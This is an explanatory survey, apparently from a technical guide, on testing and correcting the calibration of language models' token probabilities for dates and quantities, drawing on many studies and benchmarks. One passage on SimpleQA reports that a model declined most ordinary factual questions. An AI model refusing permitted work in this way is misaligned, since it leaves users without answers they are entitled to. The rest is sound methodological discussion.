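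- They switched off random parts of the network several times while it rescored the same answer, and measured how much its predictions changed. The ECE fell to 0.152 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.188 for Qwen3 4B. The method requires several passes and some labelled examples for choosing how much of the network to switch off.
- They fitted a curve that converts scores into observed accuracy, using problems with known answers. This reduced Llama 3.1 8B's ECE on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064, and as few as 50 examples already helped a lot. But the curve fitted on GSMHard made the same model's ECE on the easier GSM8K worse by 0.189.

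But if all the scores are close to 1, such a curve may simply lower them all to the average accuracy. This reduces the ECE without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

The DeepSeek rows probably make the problem look worse than it is. That model had learned to put its final answers in a box instead of after the required marker, and Ma and colleagues think this explains most of its low accuracy. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct numbers in the wrong format.

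The models calculated all of these numbers from problems that contained everything needed for a correct answer. A model that recalls the year of a treaty may write very little reasoning in which doubt could appear, so the ECE figures can't be applied to dates. Copying from the reasoning to the final line should still work the same way, though. Once the reasoning contains "signed in 1632", the 1632 in the final line will probably get a score near 1.

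### Counting the tokens on which two models disagree

Whole-response scores were also poorly calibrated on harder mathematics. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, tested eight Qwen and Gemma models on four problem sets, three of them from mathematics competitions. The usual whole-response scores had average ECEs between 0.327 and 0.424.

Li and colleagues examined a method that selects the tokens most relevant to the answer and multiplies their probabilities. They kept the selected tokens but replaced their probabilities with one constant for each combination of model and test. Calibration generally improved. Only the number of selected tokens still varied between responses, so the useful information had apparently been in that number.

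They therefore looked for a better thing to count and chose divergent tokens, on which two models strongly disagree. A second model reads the reasoning that the first one wrote, and at each position the user compares the two next-token distributions P and Q by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = H((P + Q)/2) − H(P)/2 − H(Q)/2

Here H is the entropy. Suppose one model gives the digit "3" a probability of 0.9 and "4" a probability of 0.1, and the other reverses these probabilities. Each distribution has an entropy of 0.325, but their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.693. The divergence is therefore 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both models gave "3" a probability of 0.9, the divergence would be zero. Comparing the models can thus reveal doubt about a digit even when each looks confident on its own.

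A token counts as divergent if the result exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues set for each family of models on a small sample. The confidence score then depends only on the number m of divergent tokens:

confidence = 0.95 − 0.09m, with a minimum of 0.05

A response with three divergent tokens gets a score of 0.68, and one with ten or more gets 0.05. The score's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.130. If the service doesn't return probabilities, two other models can read the response instead. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this reduced the ECE of the confidence the model stated in words from 0.321–0.402 to 0.137–0.163.

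The formula's constants are fixed, so it can't adjust to the difficulty of a test. For Qwen2.5 32B, the ECE was 0.066 on the easiest set and 0.283 on the AIME 2025 competition, where the model solved 12% of the problems. The ECEs are also hard to compare with those of Ma and colleagues. For Qwen2.5 7B, one whole-response score had an ECE of 0.453 on the set where the model solved 76% of the problems and 0.444 on the set where it solved 9%. A score that is usually high should have a much higher ECE on the second set, so the ECEs may come from samples with a different mix of right and wrong answers.

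The method can miss errors in recalled dates. Two models that learned the same wrong year from the same web pages will both give that year, and the count will stay at zero.

### A preference for small digits

Many real collections of numbers, from populations to financial records, follow Benford's law, under which the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d). About 30% of the numbers therefore start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found that the digits in a 22-terabyte collection of training text follow this pattern closely. They wanted to know whether models learn a preference for small digits from such text.

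Shao and colleagues wrote a test with seven kinds of problems, including multiplication, roots, linear equations and number sequences, and chose the problems so that each digit from 0 to 9 was equally common in the correct answers. All six open models they tested wrote too many small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of all digits instead of 10%. The researchers then looked at the first incorrect digit in each wrong answer. These digits were even more skewed, and their distribution came close to Benford's law.

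In a simpler example, Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last number in a sequence that ended with 2.95, 1.81 and 8.26. It treated 1.81 as the last number. When the last number was 1.05, it picked the right one.

The preference appeared mainly in the models' last layers, in neurons that raise the score of one particular digit. Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. The share of 1s in Mistral 7B's answers to the root problems then fell from 21.6% to 10.7%.

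But this corrected only 0.18% to 5.05% of all answers, depending on the model and task, and made some correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy changed by between −1.42 and +1.34 percentage points. For Qwen2.5 7B on linear equations, it corrected 5.05% of the answers but raised accuracy by only 0.68 points, so about 4.4% of the answers must have gone from right to wrong. These neurons evidently contribute to the errors, but switching them off does little to improve accuracy. Shao and colleagues also don't claim that the digit frequencies in the training text caused the preference, since showing this would require training models on text with different frequencies. The models they tested were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

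Digit bias is probably a better explanation for which wrong digit a model writes than for why that digit scores 0.99. Shao and colleagues selected cases with widely spread probabilities to study the preference inside the models. In such cases, a slight push towards 1 can decide which digit the model writes, but that digit may not have a high probability.

No one has tested whether recalled dates show the same bias, and there are reasons to expect a different pattern. The century largely fixes the first digits of a year, and Benford's law predicts almost equal frequencies for the fourth digit of a number. Dates also have their own biases, such as towards round or recent years. To check for a digit bias in dates, a user could collect a few hundred wrong years from one model, tally the first wrong digit in each and compare the result with the correct digits at the same positions. An easy test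 for a single number is to ask the model to write it in words, which avoids digit tokens.

### Errors that many sources repeat

Suppose 100 passages in the training text give a year for a minor treaty. The correct year is 1631, but 95 of the passages give 1632, copied from the same faulty reference book. A base model that matches these frequencies will give 1632 a probability of about 0.95, even though that year is wrong.

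Errors that differ from one another are much less harmful, because a wrong year reaches a high probability only if many passages repeat it. If 50 passages give the right year and the other 50 contain ten different wrong years, five times each, the right year gets a probability of 0.50 and each wrong year gets 0.05, so the model's top answer is still correct.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the two situations with small models and invented training text. The text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. In one version the errors were random. In another, all problems of the same type followed one consistent false rule. Krestnikov then computed the correct solution's share of the probability:

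share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total probability of all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in the text scores 50%. With random errors, the largest of the four main models (86 million parameters) scored 59%, so it favored correct solutions more than their frequency in the text would predict. With the consistent false rule, training did not filter out the error, and scores ranged from 43.5% for the smallest model to 48.8% for the largest. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

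The exception was another false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication in each solution. With that rule, the largest model gave the correct solution a probability of 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. A date also differs from a rule, because a model can apply a rule to new cases but has to store each date. The experiment still supports the main point about the treaty, that a mistake doesn't get a lower probability just because it is a mistake.

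According to *Truthful AI* (2021), GPT-3 answered that people typically use 10% of their brain, a popular myth. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test made up of questions that many people get wrong, a smaller model, GPT-J, answered "about 20 percent". That is also false, but it isn't the popular figure, so a famous misconception does not always make the famous number the model's most probable answer.

In a better documented case, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) wrongly gave August 2023 as the end of its knowledge. The HKUST Library in Hong Kong reports that Ai2 traced the error to its post-training data, and The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* also names fine-tuning examples as the source. Van Adrichem and colleagues similarly found that when models from the same family, OLMo 2, gave the current year, their answer came from fine-tuning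 data and had a fairly high probability.

Ai2 found the source of the August 2023 claim with a search tool. The tool, described in *OLMoTrace* (2025), finds long, distinctive passages in a model's response that also appear word for word in the training data. The Decoder reports that this data contains about 4.6 trillion tokens. Jiacheng Liu, the tool's lead researcher, told GeekWire that some documents contain false statements, which led to the model's error.

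Ai2 offers the tool for three of its own models, and it can work with any other model whose training data the user can access. A user who suspects a repeated error will get more relevant matches by searching for a phrase that contains both the event and the year, because "1632" alone appears in many unrelated documents. A match only shows that the model could have learned the phrase from that document. Both true and false statements have matches, and a model may have learned a date from passages with different wording.

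Models do not reproduce every popular error. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) compared people with language models on myths such as the idea that people are either left-brained or right-brained, and the models were less likely to believe them. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), however, language models gave wrong responses to 44.8% of statements about autism, compared with 36.2% for people. The models still did better than people on some myths that scientific writing has widely debunked, such as the claim that screen use causes autism.

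Neither comparison deals with numbers, but the second suggests that a model can learn corrections of famous errors more easily than corrections of obscure ones. The training text contains many corrections of a famous myth along with the myth itself, but it may contain no corrections of a wrong date for a minor treaty.

These errors are the hardest to detect from the model's output. The model is likely to give the same wrong year when the question is reworded or repeated, and so are other models that learned from the same websites. If the model has also learned the correct figure, mentioning that figure in the prompt may lead the model to give it, as the bank balance did with the old height of Mount Bartle Frere. Otherwise the user has to check a source outside the model, preferably one close to the event, such as the text of the treaty or the report of the survey. Websites that copied the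 same reference book count as one source.

### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model may also give a wrong answer with high confidence even though it gives the right one when the question comes in a different prompt. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in two large collections of general knowledge questions. They used Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and their procedure had three steps:

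1. They asked each question six times, after a few sample questions with answers. If all six responses were correct, they counted the answer as something the model knew.
2. They asked the question again with a different introduction. In one version, the user sounded like a child who needed help with a school project. In another, a weak student named Bob only had to pass a test, and the text contained deliberate typing errors.
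3. If the answer was now wrong, they measured the model's certainty, for example by the probability of the answer's first token, and compared it with a threshold.

Between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers were above the threshold. Post-training seemed to make the problem worse. About 20% of the Mistral base model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

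The introductions, especially the one about Bob, may have encouraged mistakes. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, therefore added ordinary requests for help and standard instructions to be accurate, which human judges rated as neutral. The models still gave wrong answers to 4% to 11% of the questions they had answered correctly six times. With these prompts, the models' certainty was above the threshold for 9% to 43% of the errors, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. One model correctly named a solid figure with five flat faces as a pentahedron, then changed its answer to "pentagon" after an instruction to be fully correct and factual.

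The follow-up also tested whether the models had stored the answers they got wrong, by shifting their internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models had answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% on questions they had never answered correctly. The difference supports the division into two kinds of error, although most errors of both kinds remained.

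The percentages of confident errors are shares of the wrong answers only, so they can make confident errors seem more common than they were. With the child's introduction and one set of questions, the Mistral base model gave 691 wrong answers and 18,916 right ones. If 20% of the wrong answers had a probability above 0.5, there were about 138 confident errors, or 0.7% of all answers. Even if only half of the right answers had passed the same threshold, just 1.4% of the answers above it would have been wrong. That share would be higher in ordinary use, because these were all questions the model could normally answer.

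Simhi and colleagues also set the threshold for certainty at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones, which was low for some models. Their examples of certain errors include answers with probabilities of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49. A calibrated model would be wrong more than half the time at these probabilities. The examples from post-trained models, at 0.89, 0.98 and 0.99, are much stronger evidence.

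Some answers counted as errors may be correct. One question asks for the measure of the number of different species in an area. The answer key lists "biodiversity" and counts "species richness" as wrong, though that is the usual term. Another asks who played the mother on *Lost in Space* and accepts only June Lockhart, from the original series, although Molly Parker played the role in the remake. To limit this problem, the researchers removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors as doubtful in the first study, and in the second they checked 40 by hand and found only one that was essentially correct.

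The probability measure's main weakness for dates and quantities is that it uses only the first token of the answer. If a model writes years digit by digit, that token is usually a nearly certain "1", so almost every wrong year would count as a confident error.

Some evidence suggests that models can fail on dates they otherwise handle well. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) compares a fact in its correct period with the same fact in wrong ones. Even for facts where the correct date won at least 95% of these comparisons, some wrong dates beat it, and a sizeable share of those lay far outside the period in which the fact was true. Such failures were rarer for facts with even higher success rates but still occurred at 99%.

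Asking the question again with a different introduction catches some of these errors. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors that a model made with two different neutral prompts. On one set of questions, with confidence measured by token probability, 26% to 41% of the errors that were confident with at least one prompt were confident with both. For random samples of errors of the same size, the overlap was 5% to 14%. If the two prompts produce equally many confident errors, an error that appears with one has a 41% to 58% chance of appearing with the other, so a second prompt would miss about half of them.

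## Testing token probabilities against accuracy

The rate of confident errors varies with the model, the prompt and the kind of question, so anyone who wants to rely on token probabilities for dates and quantities has to test them on many questions with known answers.

### Choosing the questions

The questions should range from events that thousands of websites describe to events with one short article, because the same score may correspond to different levels of accuracy for the two. The tester can get this range by drawing events at random from a long list, such as all the treaties in an encyclopedia. The tester also needs a rough measure of how well known each event is, such as how often people viewed its article in the past year.

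OpenAI's SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), is a well-known ready-made collection of 4,326 short questions. About 1,420 of the answers (32.8%) are dates and about 660 (15.3%) are numbers. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time, so the writers had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". A second person answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched.

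After a third person had answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% were still flawed. For example, reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, and an exhibition showed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015. A 3% error rate in the answer key matters most for the highest scores, since a model that is always right when its score is 0.99 would appear to be right only 97% of the time.

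A more serious drawback of SimpleQA is that its selection of hard questions can make a calibrated model look overconfident. The writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a score of 0.9 and gets 900 right. If a test keeps all 100 questions the model got wrong but only half of those it got right, accuracy drops to 450 out of 550, or 82%, while the score for each answer is still 0.9. The distortion is probably worst for the models used in the selection and those closely related to them.

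Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the collection down to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. Of the original questions, 119 were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that gets one of these wrong may well get the others wrong for the same reason, so they provide less evidence than 119 unrelated questions. Haas and colleagues removed the near-duplicates, but they also favoured questions that three leading models had all answered incorrectly, which again makes calibration look worse than it is.

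Published questions can also end up in training data. The research group Epoch AI suspects this happened with one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, according to its page *SimpleQA Verified*, which gives the group's own results on the 1,000 questions. Newly written questions avoid the problem.

Some models decline many questions. When Epoch AI asked the questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. If a model answers only when it is fairly sure, a test covers only the questions it was fairly sure about. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding a note that a wrong guess carried no penalty. Across the models it retested, the share of declined questions fell from an average of 15% to under 1%.

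### Fixing the precision and the grading rule

Before looking at any scores, the tester has to decide how exact an answer must be. For dates, the question and the answer key should both specify a year, a month or a day. Haas and colleagues had to correct several keys that were more or less specific than the question. For numbers, they used the following rule:

| Kind of number | Accepted answers |
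|---|---|
| Counts up to 50 and values that are exact by nature | Exact match only |
| Quantities from 51 to 10,000 | Within about 1% |
| Quantities above 10,000 | Within about 5% |

One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The answer key gives 8,282, so the rule accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. The original instructions required every significant figure to match, so a model that answered 8,333 was graded wrong. Under the new instructions, the same answer is correct.

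When Haas and colleagues added the ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. Only about a fifth of those questions had numerical answers, so the new rule raised the score on them by roughly 10 percentage points. A model's confidence in quantities could therefore look too high under the old rule but about right under the new one.

The confidence score has to use the same tolerance as the grading. If an answer counts as right when it is within 1% of the truth, the score for 8,333 should be the total probability of all numbers within about 1% of 8,333. The probability of exactly 8,333 would be far too low a score and would make the model look underconfident.

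Many studies use another language model or a text classifier to grade answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that standard classifiers often fail to match a number in digits with the same number in words, and that they accept dates that are close to the correct one but wrong. Common grading criteria also penalise a full date when the answer key gives only the year. For dates and quantities, a short program that converts every answer to a standard form and compares the results is safer.

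### How many answers a test needs

The number of answers needed to estimate an accuracy p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating an accuracy of 90% with a 95% confidence interval of ±5 percentage points requires about 140 answers (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025 = 138). If the accuracy is near 50%, the same margin requires 384 answers. Narrowing the margin to ±2 points at 90% accuracy requires 864.

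These figures are for one range of scores. If only a fifth of a model's answers score near 0.9, getting 140 of them takes 700 questions. A test with five ranges of scores and separate results for dates, counts and measurements has 15 groups, so it needs at least 2,100 answers. By Epoch AI's count, 22% of the answers in SimpleQA Verified are dates and 19% are numbers, or about 220 and 190 answers. That is enough to test one range of scores for each type, but not a whole curve.

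Testing very high scores takes even more answers. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 5% chance of getting 300 answers in a row right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a tester needs about 300 answers without an error to show that accuracy is above 99%.

### Computing and plotting the scores

The tester then computes each answer's probability by the method described earlier, including the end of the number and all equivalent forms. Commercial services don't report all of the probability. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), which also computes the probabilities of two-digit numbers from their digits, flags any case where the listed valid answers cover less than 0.90 of the probability and excludes it from analyses that need the full distribution. In a calibration test, the same rule would remove mostly uncertain answers and leave the confident ones, so it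 is better to keep the flagged answers and report upper and lower bounds for their scores.

To show the result in a reliability diagram, the tester groups the answers by score and plots each group's accuracy against its average score. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. Each point should have an error bar, and reporting the expected calibration error (ECE) and the AUROC next to the diagram is helpful.

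Dates, counts and measurements need separate reliability diagrams, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the types are combined. Suppose a model gives 200 dates and 200 counts, all with scores of 0.70. If 80% of the dates and 60% of the counts are right, the combined accuracy is 70% and the ECE is zero, although the score is 10 points too low for dates and 10 points too high for counts. Combining famous and obscure events can hide errors in the same way.

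### Repeated answers to SimpleQA

Wei and colleagues ran a simpler version of such a test in 2024. They asked four OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1, then compared the most frequent answer's share of the 100 responses with its accuracy. The share estimates the answer's probability, so this works even for models that don't return logprobs.

For all four models, answers that recurred more often were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, an early model that reasons before answering, an answer's share of the responses roughly matched how often such answers were right. But Wei and colleagues grouped answers by matching their text, so they may have counted "20 July 1969" and "July 20, 1969" as different answers. If so, the true shares and o1-preview's confidence were higher than measured.

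These results are now mainly of historical interest. The best of the four models, o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly. By December 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% correctly on SimpleQA Verified. Wei and colleagues did not report the relation between frequency and accuracy separately for dates and numbers.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues ran a much larger test, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics).

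Each question came after five sample questions with answers, and the model generated 50 responses to it at temperature 1. The samples led the model to answer with a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or, for the mathematical questions only, a chain of thought followed by the answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues then grouped the 50 responses by meaning. When the responses were full sentences, another language model first extracted the core answer, writing a date such as "August 1, 1990" as "1990-08-01". For trivia and factual questions, it also identified which answers were equivalent. The tested model's confidence was the share of responses in the largest group, and the model was counted as right if that group's answer matched the key.

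This share estimates the answer probability that one can compute from tokens, but with only 50 responses it overstates low values. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays, there is a 97% chance that at least two of its 50 responses agree. The largest group's share is then at least 0.04, although each date's true probability is 0.0027.

More than 650 combinations of model, questions and style gave a fairly clear pattern:

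| Model | Style of answer | Trivia and factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Short or one sentence | Nearly always well calibrated | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Chain of thought | Not tested | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Short or one sentence | Often overconfident | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained | Chain of thought | Not tested | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

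Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated when they answered directly. Among base models, calibration had no visible relation to accuracy, so a model that answers few questions correctly can still have appropriately low confidence in its answers.

### Why base models should be calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this result with a three-step argument but fully prove only the first step. They show that a model's confidence in groups of answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no simple correction of a particular kind would lower its cross-entropy loss. Such a correction multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by the same factor, which depends only on that group's probability.

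The model in the earlier example is right 60% of the time when it gives the largest group a probability of 0.70. Its average penalty for choosing between that group and the rest is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the group's probability to 0.60 would reduce the penalty to 0.673.

The second step is the assumption, mentioned earlier, that training has already made every such correction that is easy to learn.

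The third step asks when a correction is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it cannot simply lower the probability of a finished answer. It has to change the probability of each token according to where that token is likely to lead. If g is the chance of ending in the favoured group after writing a certain token, and f is the factor for that group, then

new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − g + f × g)

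In the model that gives "196" a probability of 0.90 and then "9" a probability of 0.70, 1969 has a probability of 0.63. Suppose it should be 0.50, which requires f = 0.587, and that no other first token can lead to 1969. After "196", g is 0.70, so the factor for "196" is 1 − 0.70 + 0.587 × 0.70 = 0.711. The probability of "196" falls from 0.90 to 0.865, and the probability of "9" after it falls from 0.70 to 0.578, so 1969 now has a probability of 0.50.

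To make this correction, the model must compute g at every step, including before the first token. This means predicting how its own answers will be distributed, but it doesn't require identifying the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if this distribution is easy to compute, the correction is easy too, but they don't prove that a real model will learn it.

They also tested whether this ability goes along with good calibration. For five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained small add-ons to state the distribution of answers the model would otherwise have produced, immediately after it was given a GSM8K question. Where an add-on did this well, the original model was also well calibrated. The worst cases were the models that reasoned first and the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

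### How post-training and reasoning change the result

The argument applies only to cross-entropy training, which some kinds of post-training also use. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base model Mistral 7B, a version that others had trained further on sample responses, and a third version that had also learned from preferences between pairs of responses. The second version, whose further training used cross-entropy loss, stayed fairly well calibrated, like the base model. The third was considerably less well calibrated. This is only one family of models, but it suggests that post-trained models can differ widely in calibration.

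The argument also fails for chain of thought, because a model that needs several steps to solve a problem usually can't predict its final answer at the start. The base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident, because their most frequent answer to a GSM8K problem was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 responses.

The result from Nakkiran and colleagues is consistent with the high scores that Ma and colleagues measured for final numbers after a chain of thought. Ma and colleagues read the probability of a number after one chain of thought, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues averaged over 50 of them. A model could give every final number a probability near 1 and still produce different numbers across attempts.

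### What the theory implies for years and quantities

The theory predicts that a base model will be well calibrated when it answers with just a year, because it has little to work out first. The same argument applies to any grouping of answers that the model can predict, so calibration could also be good for decades, or for populations rounded to the nearest million. Good calibration is more doubtful for quantities that need calculation, such as the number of days between two battles. But even on the mathematical questions, base models were well calibrated when they had to answer immediately.

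The prediction applies only on average, and only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions. It should also fail when most websites have copied a wrong date from the same book.

They also outline a version of the theory for separate groups of questions. A model should be calibrated on each of two groups if it can easily predict its own answers and tell which group a question belongs to. A model can probably tell a world war from a minor treaty, so it is more likely to be calibrated on both. It has no obvious way to tell treaties with correct dates on the web from those with wrong ones, so both kinds would get the same score. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, models were overconfident about people they had never seen, which suggests that recognising obscure subjects is not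 always easy either.

### The same answer in different scoring contexts

A test result applies only to the prompt used in the test. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the prompt's effect by keeping the answers fixed and changing the text before them. They paired five post-trained models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with four question sets, for 20 combinations.

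Kim and Kang first asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then computed the length-normalised probability of the same answer in other contexts, including one that contained only the question and the word "Answer:".

| Average over 20 combinations | Bare question | Prompt that produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token score | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 |
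| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 |

With the bare question, the scores were barely better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but they were clearly useful with the original prompt, which gave a higher AUROC in all 20 combinations.

On average, the ECE hardly changed between the bare context and the original prompt, but the scores went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The average score was below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations in the bare context and above it in all 20 under the original prompt. Reporting only the ECE would hide this change.

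Most of the change came from the instruction. When Kim and Kang replaced the plain question with a request for the shortest possible guess, without mentioning confidence, the average score rose from 0.185 to 0.562 and the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. This is probably because a chatbot tends to answer a plain question with a full sentence, so its reply is unlikely to start with a bare "1969" even if the sentence would almost certainly give that year. Adding up the probabilities of all the forms of an answer should recover some of the missing probability, but Kim and Kang did not test this.

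Larger models with up to 72 billion parameters showed the same shift. The shift was weaker in base models, where the AUROC rose in only 9 of the 20 combinations.

Kim and Kang also repeated the test with answers the models gave when asked for a short guess. The AUROC was highest, at 0.775, when they read the scores under that same request, so it is safest to read a score in the prompt that produced the answer. The study's questions cover general knowledge, science and other school subjects, not numbers in particular, so the size of the effect on dates and quantities is unknown.

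### The missing breakdown by answer type

No published study seems to report calibration separately for dates, counts and measurements, which is the main gap in the evidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares 15 models by type of question but has no separate results for dates or quantities. It finds that most of the models are well calibrated on mathematics and badly calibrated on questions whose answers nobody can know.

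Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested 29 models on 7,731 facts from the database Wikidata, also without such a breakdown. They had each model compare a true statement with false ones, such as different places of death for the same person, and rescaled the statements' probabilities to add up to 1. Most models were overconfident, including base models.

This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' results, but the rescaling may explain much of the difference. Many questions had only six or seven options, and rescaling gives the leading option a high score even if the model would normally have written something else. When Kissling and colleagues increased the number of options, the calibration of the smallest models improved considerably, while larger models stopped improving after 15 to 20 options. Anyone who scores a list of candidate years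 should therefore use a long list or avoid rescaling.

Someone could do a first breakdown by dates and numbers using existing results, because Wei and colleagues classified the SimpleQA answers by type and Nakkiran and colleagues ran dozens of models on the questions. The way OpenAI's writers selected the questions would still affect the outcome, and someone would have to divide the numbers further into counts and measurements.

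### Correcting the scores

If a test shows that a model's scores are too high or too low, the tester can fit a curve that converts them into realistic ones. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two constants, a and b:

corrected score = σ(a × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b)

Here s is the original score, and σ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. The tester chooses a and b so that the corrected scores best fit the observed right and wrong answers. A value of a below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and b moves all scores up or down.

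Isotonic regression does not assume any particular shape. It requires only that a higher original score never gets a lower corrected one. Where the observed accuracy falls as the score rises, it merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their joint average. Suppose a test has 100 answers at each of five scores:

| Original score | Observed accuracy | After isotonic regression | After Platt scaling (a = 0.60, b = −0.57) |
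|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.70 | 55% | 0.525 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.525 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Isotonic regression can fit any rising pattern, but with little data it also fits noise in the sample. Platt scaling is more stable but works badly when the true relation doesn't follow the sigmoid curve it assumes. Ma and colleagues often found that 50 examples were enough to fit a curve, but 50 are too few to check the result precisely.

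Neither method improves the model's answers. Platt scaling with a > 0 keeps the answers ranked in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly by creating ties, as it does here for 0.70 and 0.80.

The tester has to check the corrected scores on new questions, because a curve tends to look better on the answers used to fit it than on others. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, uses 1,000 SimpleQA questions to adjust the temperature and another 1,000 for its main experiments.

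A correction may also fail when the prompt changes. Kim and Kang fitted correction curves in one scoring context and applied them to the same answers in the other. They measured the results by Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. In the bare context, isotonic regression fitted in that context gave a Brier score of 0.196. The curve fitted in the other context gave about 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 from always giving a confidence of 0.5.

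A correction fitted on famous events can fail on obscure ones. Suppose that among answers with a score of 0.9, a model gets 98% right for famous events and 60% right for obscure ones. A correction fitted on the famous events would raise the score to 0.98, which increases the error for obscure events. A correction fitted on an equal mix of the two would give 0.79, which is right on average but too low for famous events and too high for obscure ones. If the proportions change, 0.79 is no longer right on average either.

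The curve uses only the score, so it cannot separate the two groups. The tester can fit a separate curve for each level of obscurity, or add a measure such as article views as a second input. Separate curves each need their own checked answers, which are hardest to find for obscure events because few sources exist and they may have copied from one another.

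## Other measures: error ranges, repeated answers, stated confidence and internal activations

The tests described so far count each answer as right or wrong, with some tolerance for large quantities, but they don't measure how far off a wrong answer is. For the treaty of 1631, a model that answers 1632 has made a much smaller mistake than one that answers 1731, even if both models gave their answers the same probability.

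### Answers that are nearly right

Suppose a model gives each year from 1629 to 1633 a probability of 0.2 for one event, and gives 1066 and 1966 a probability of 0.5 each for another. The highest probability for a single year is greater for the second event, but the first distribution is more useful for most purposes. If the probabilities are accurate, 1631 is certain to be within two years of the first event's true date and has a 60% chance of being within one. The second distribution's average is 1516, which is 450 years from both possible dates.

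Which single number to report depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a model has to say how many ships were in a fleet and its probabilities are:

| Ships | Probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.25 |
| 45 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.20 |

The mode, or most probable value, is 10, which is the best answer if only an exact match counts, as in a quiz. The median, the value at which the running total of the probabilities passes one half, is 40. It is slightly less likely to be exactly right (25% instead of 30%), but its expected error is 12 ships, compared with 24 for the mode. No number has a lower expected error than the median, so it is the better choice when a close answer is nearly as good as an exact one.

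The median isn't useful when the probability is split between two distant clusters. For the event dated to 1066 or 1966 with equal probability, every year in between is a median. It is better to report both years and check whether the question was vague.

An interval also tells the reader how large the error might be. A central 90% interval leaves out 5% of the probability at each end. Adding values from most to least probable until their total probability reaches 90% gives the smallest possible set instead. If the probability is split between 1066 and 1966, the central interval spans 900 years, while the set contains only those two years.

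A user who can't see enough of the distribution can estimate the interval by asking the model the same question repeatedly, each time in a new conversation. If the user collects 19 answers, a 20th would fall outside their range at most 10% of the time, because each of the 20 is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. The range is therefore a rough 90% interval for the model's answers, though the true value may lie outside it.

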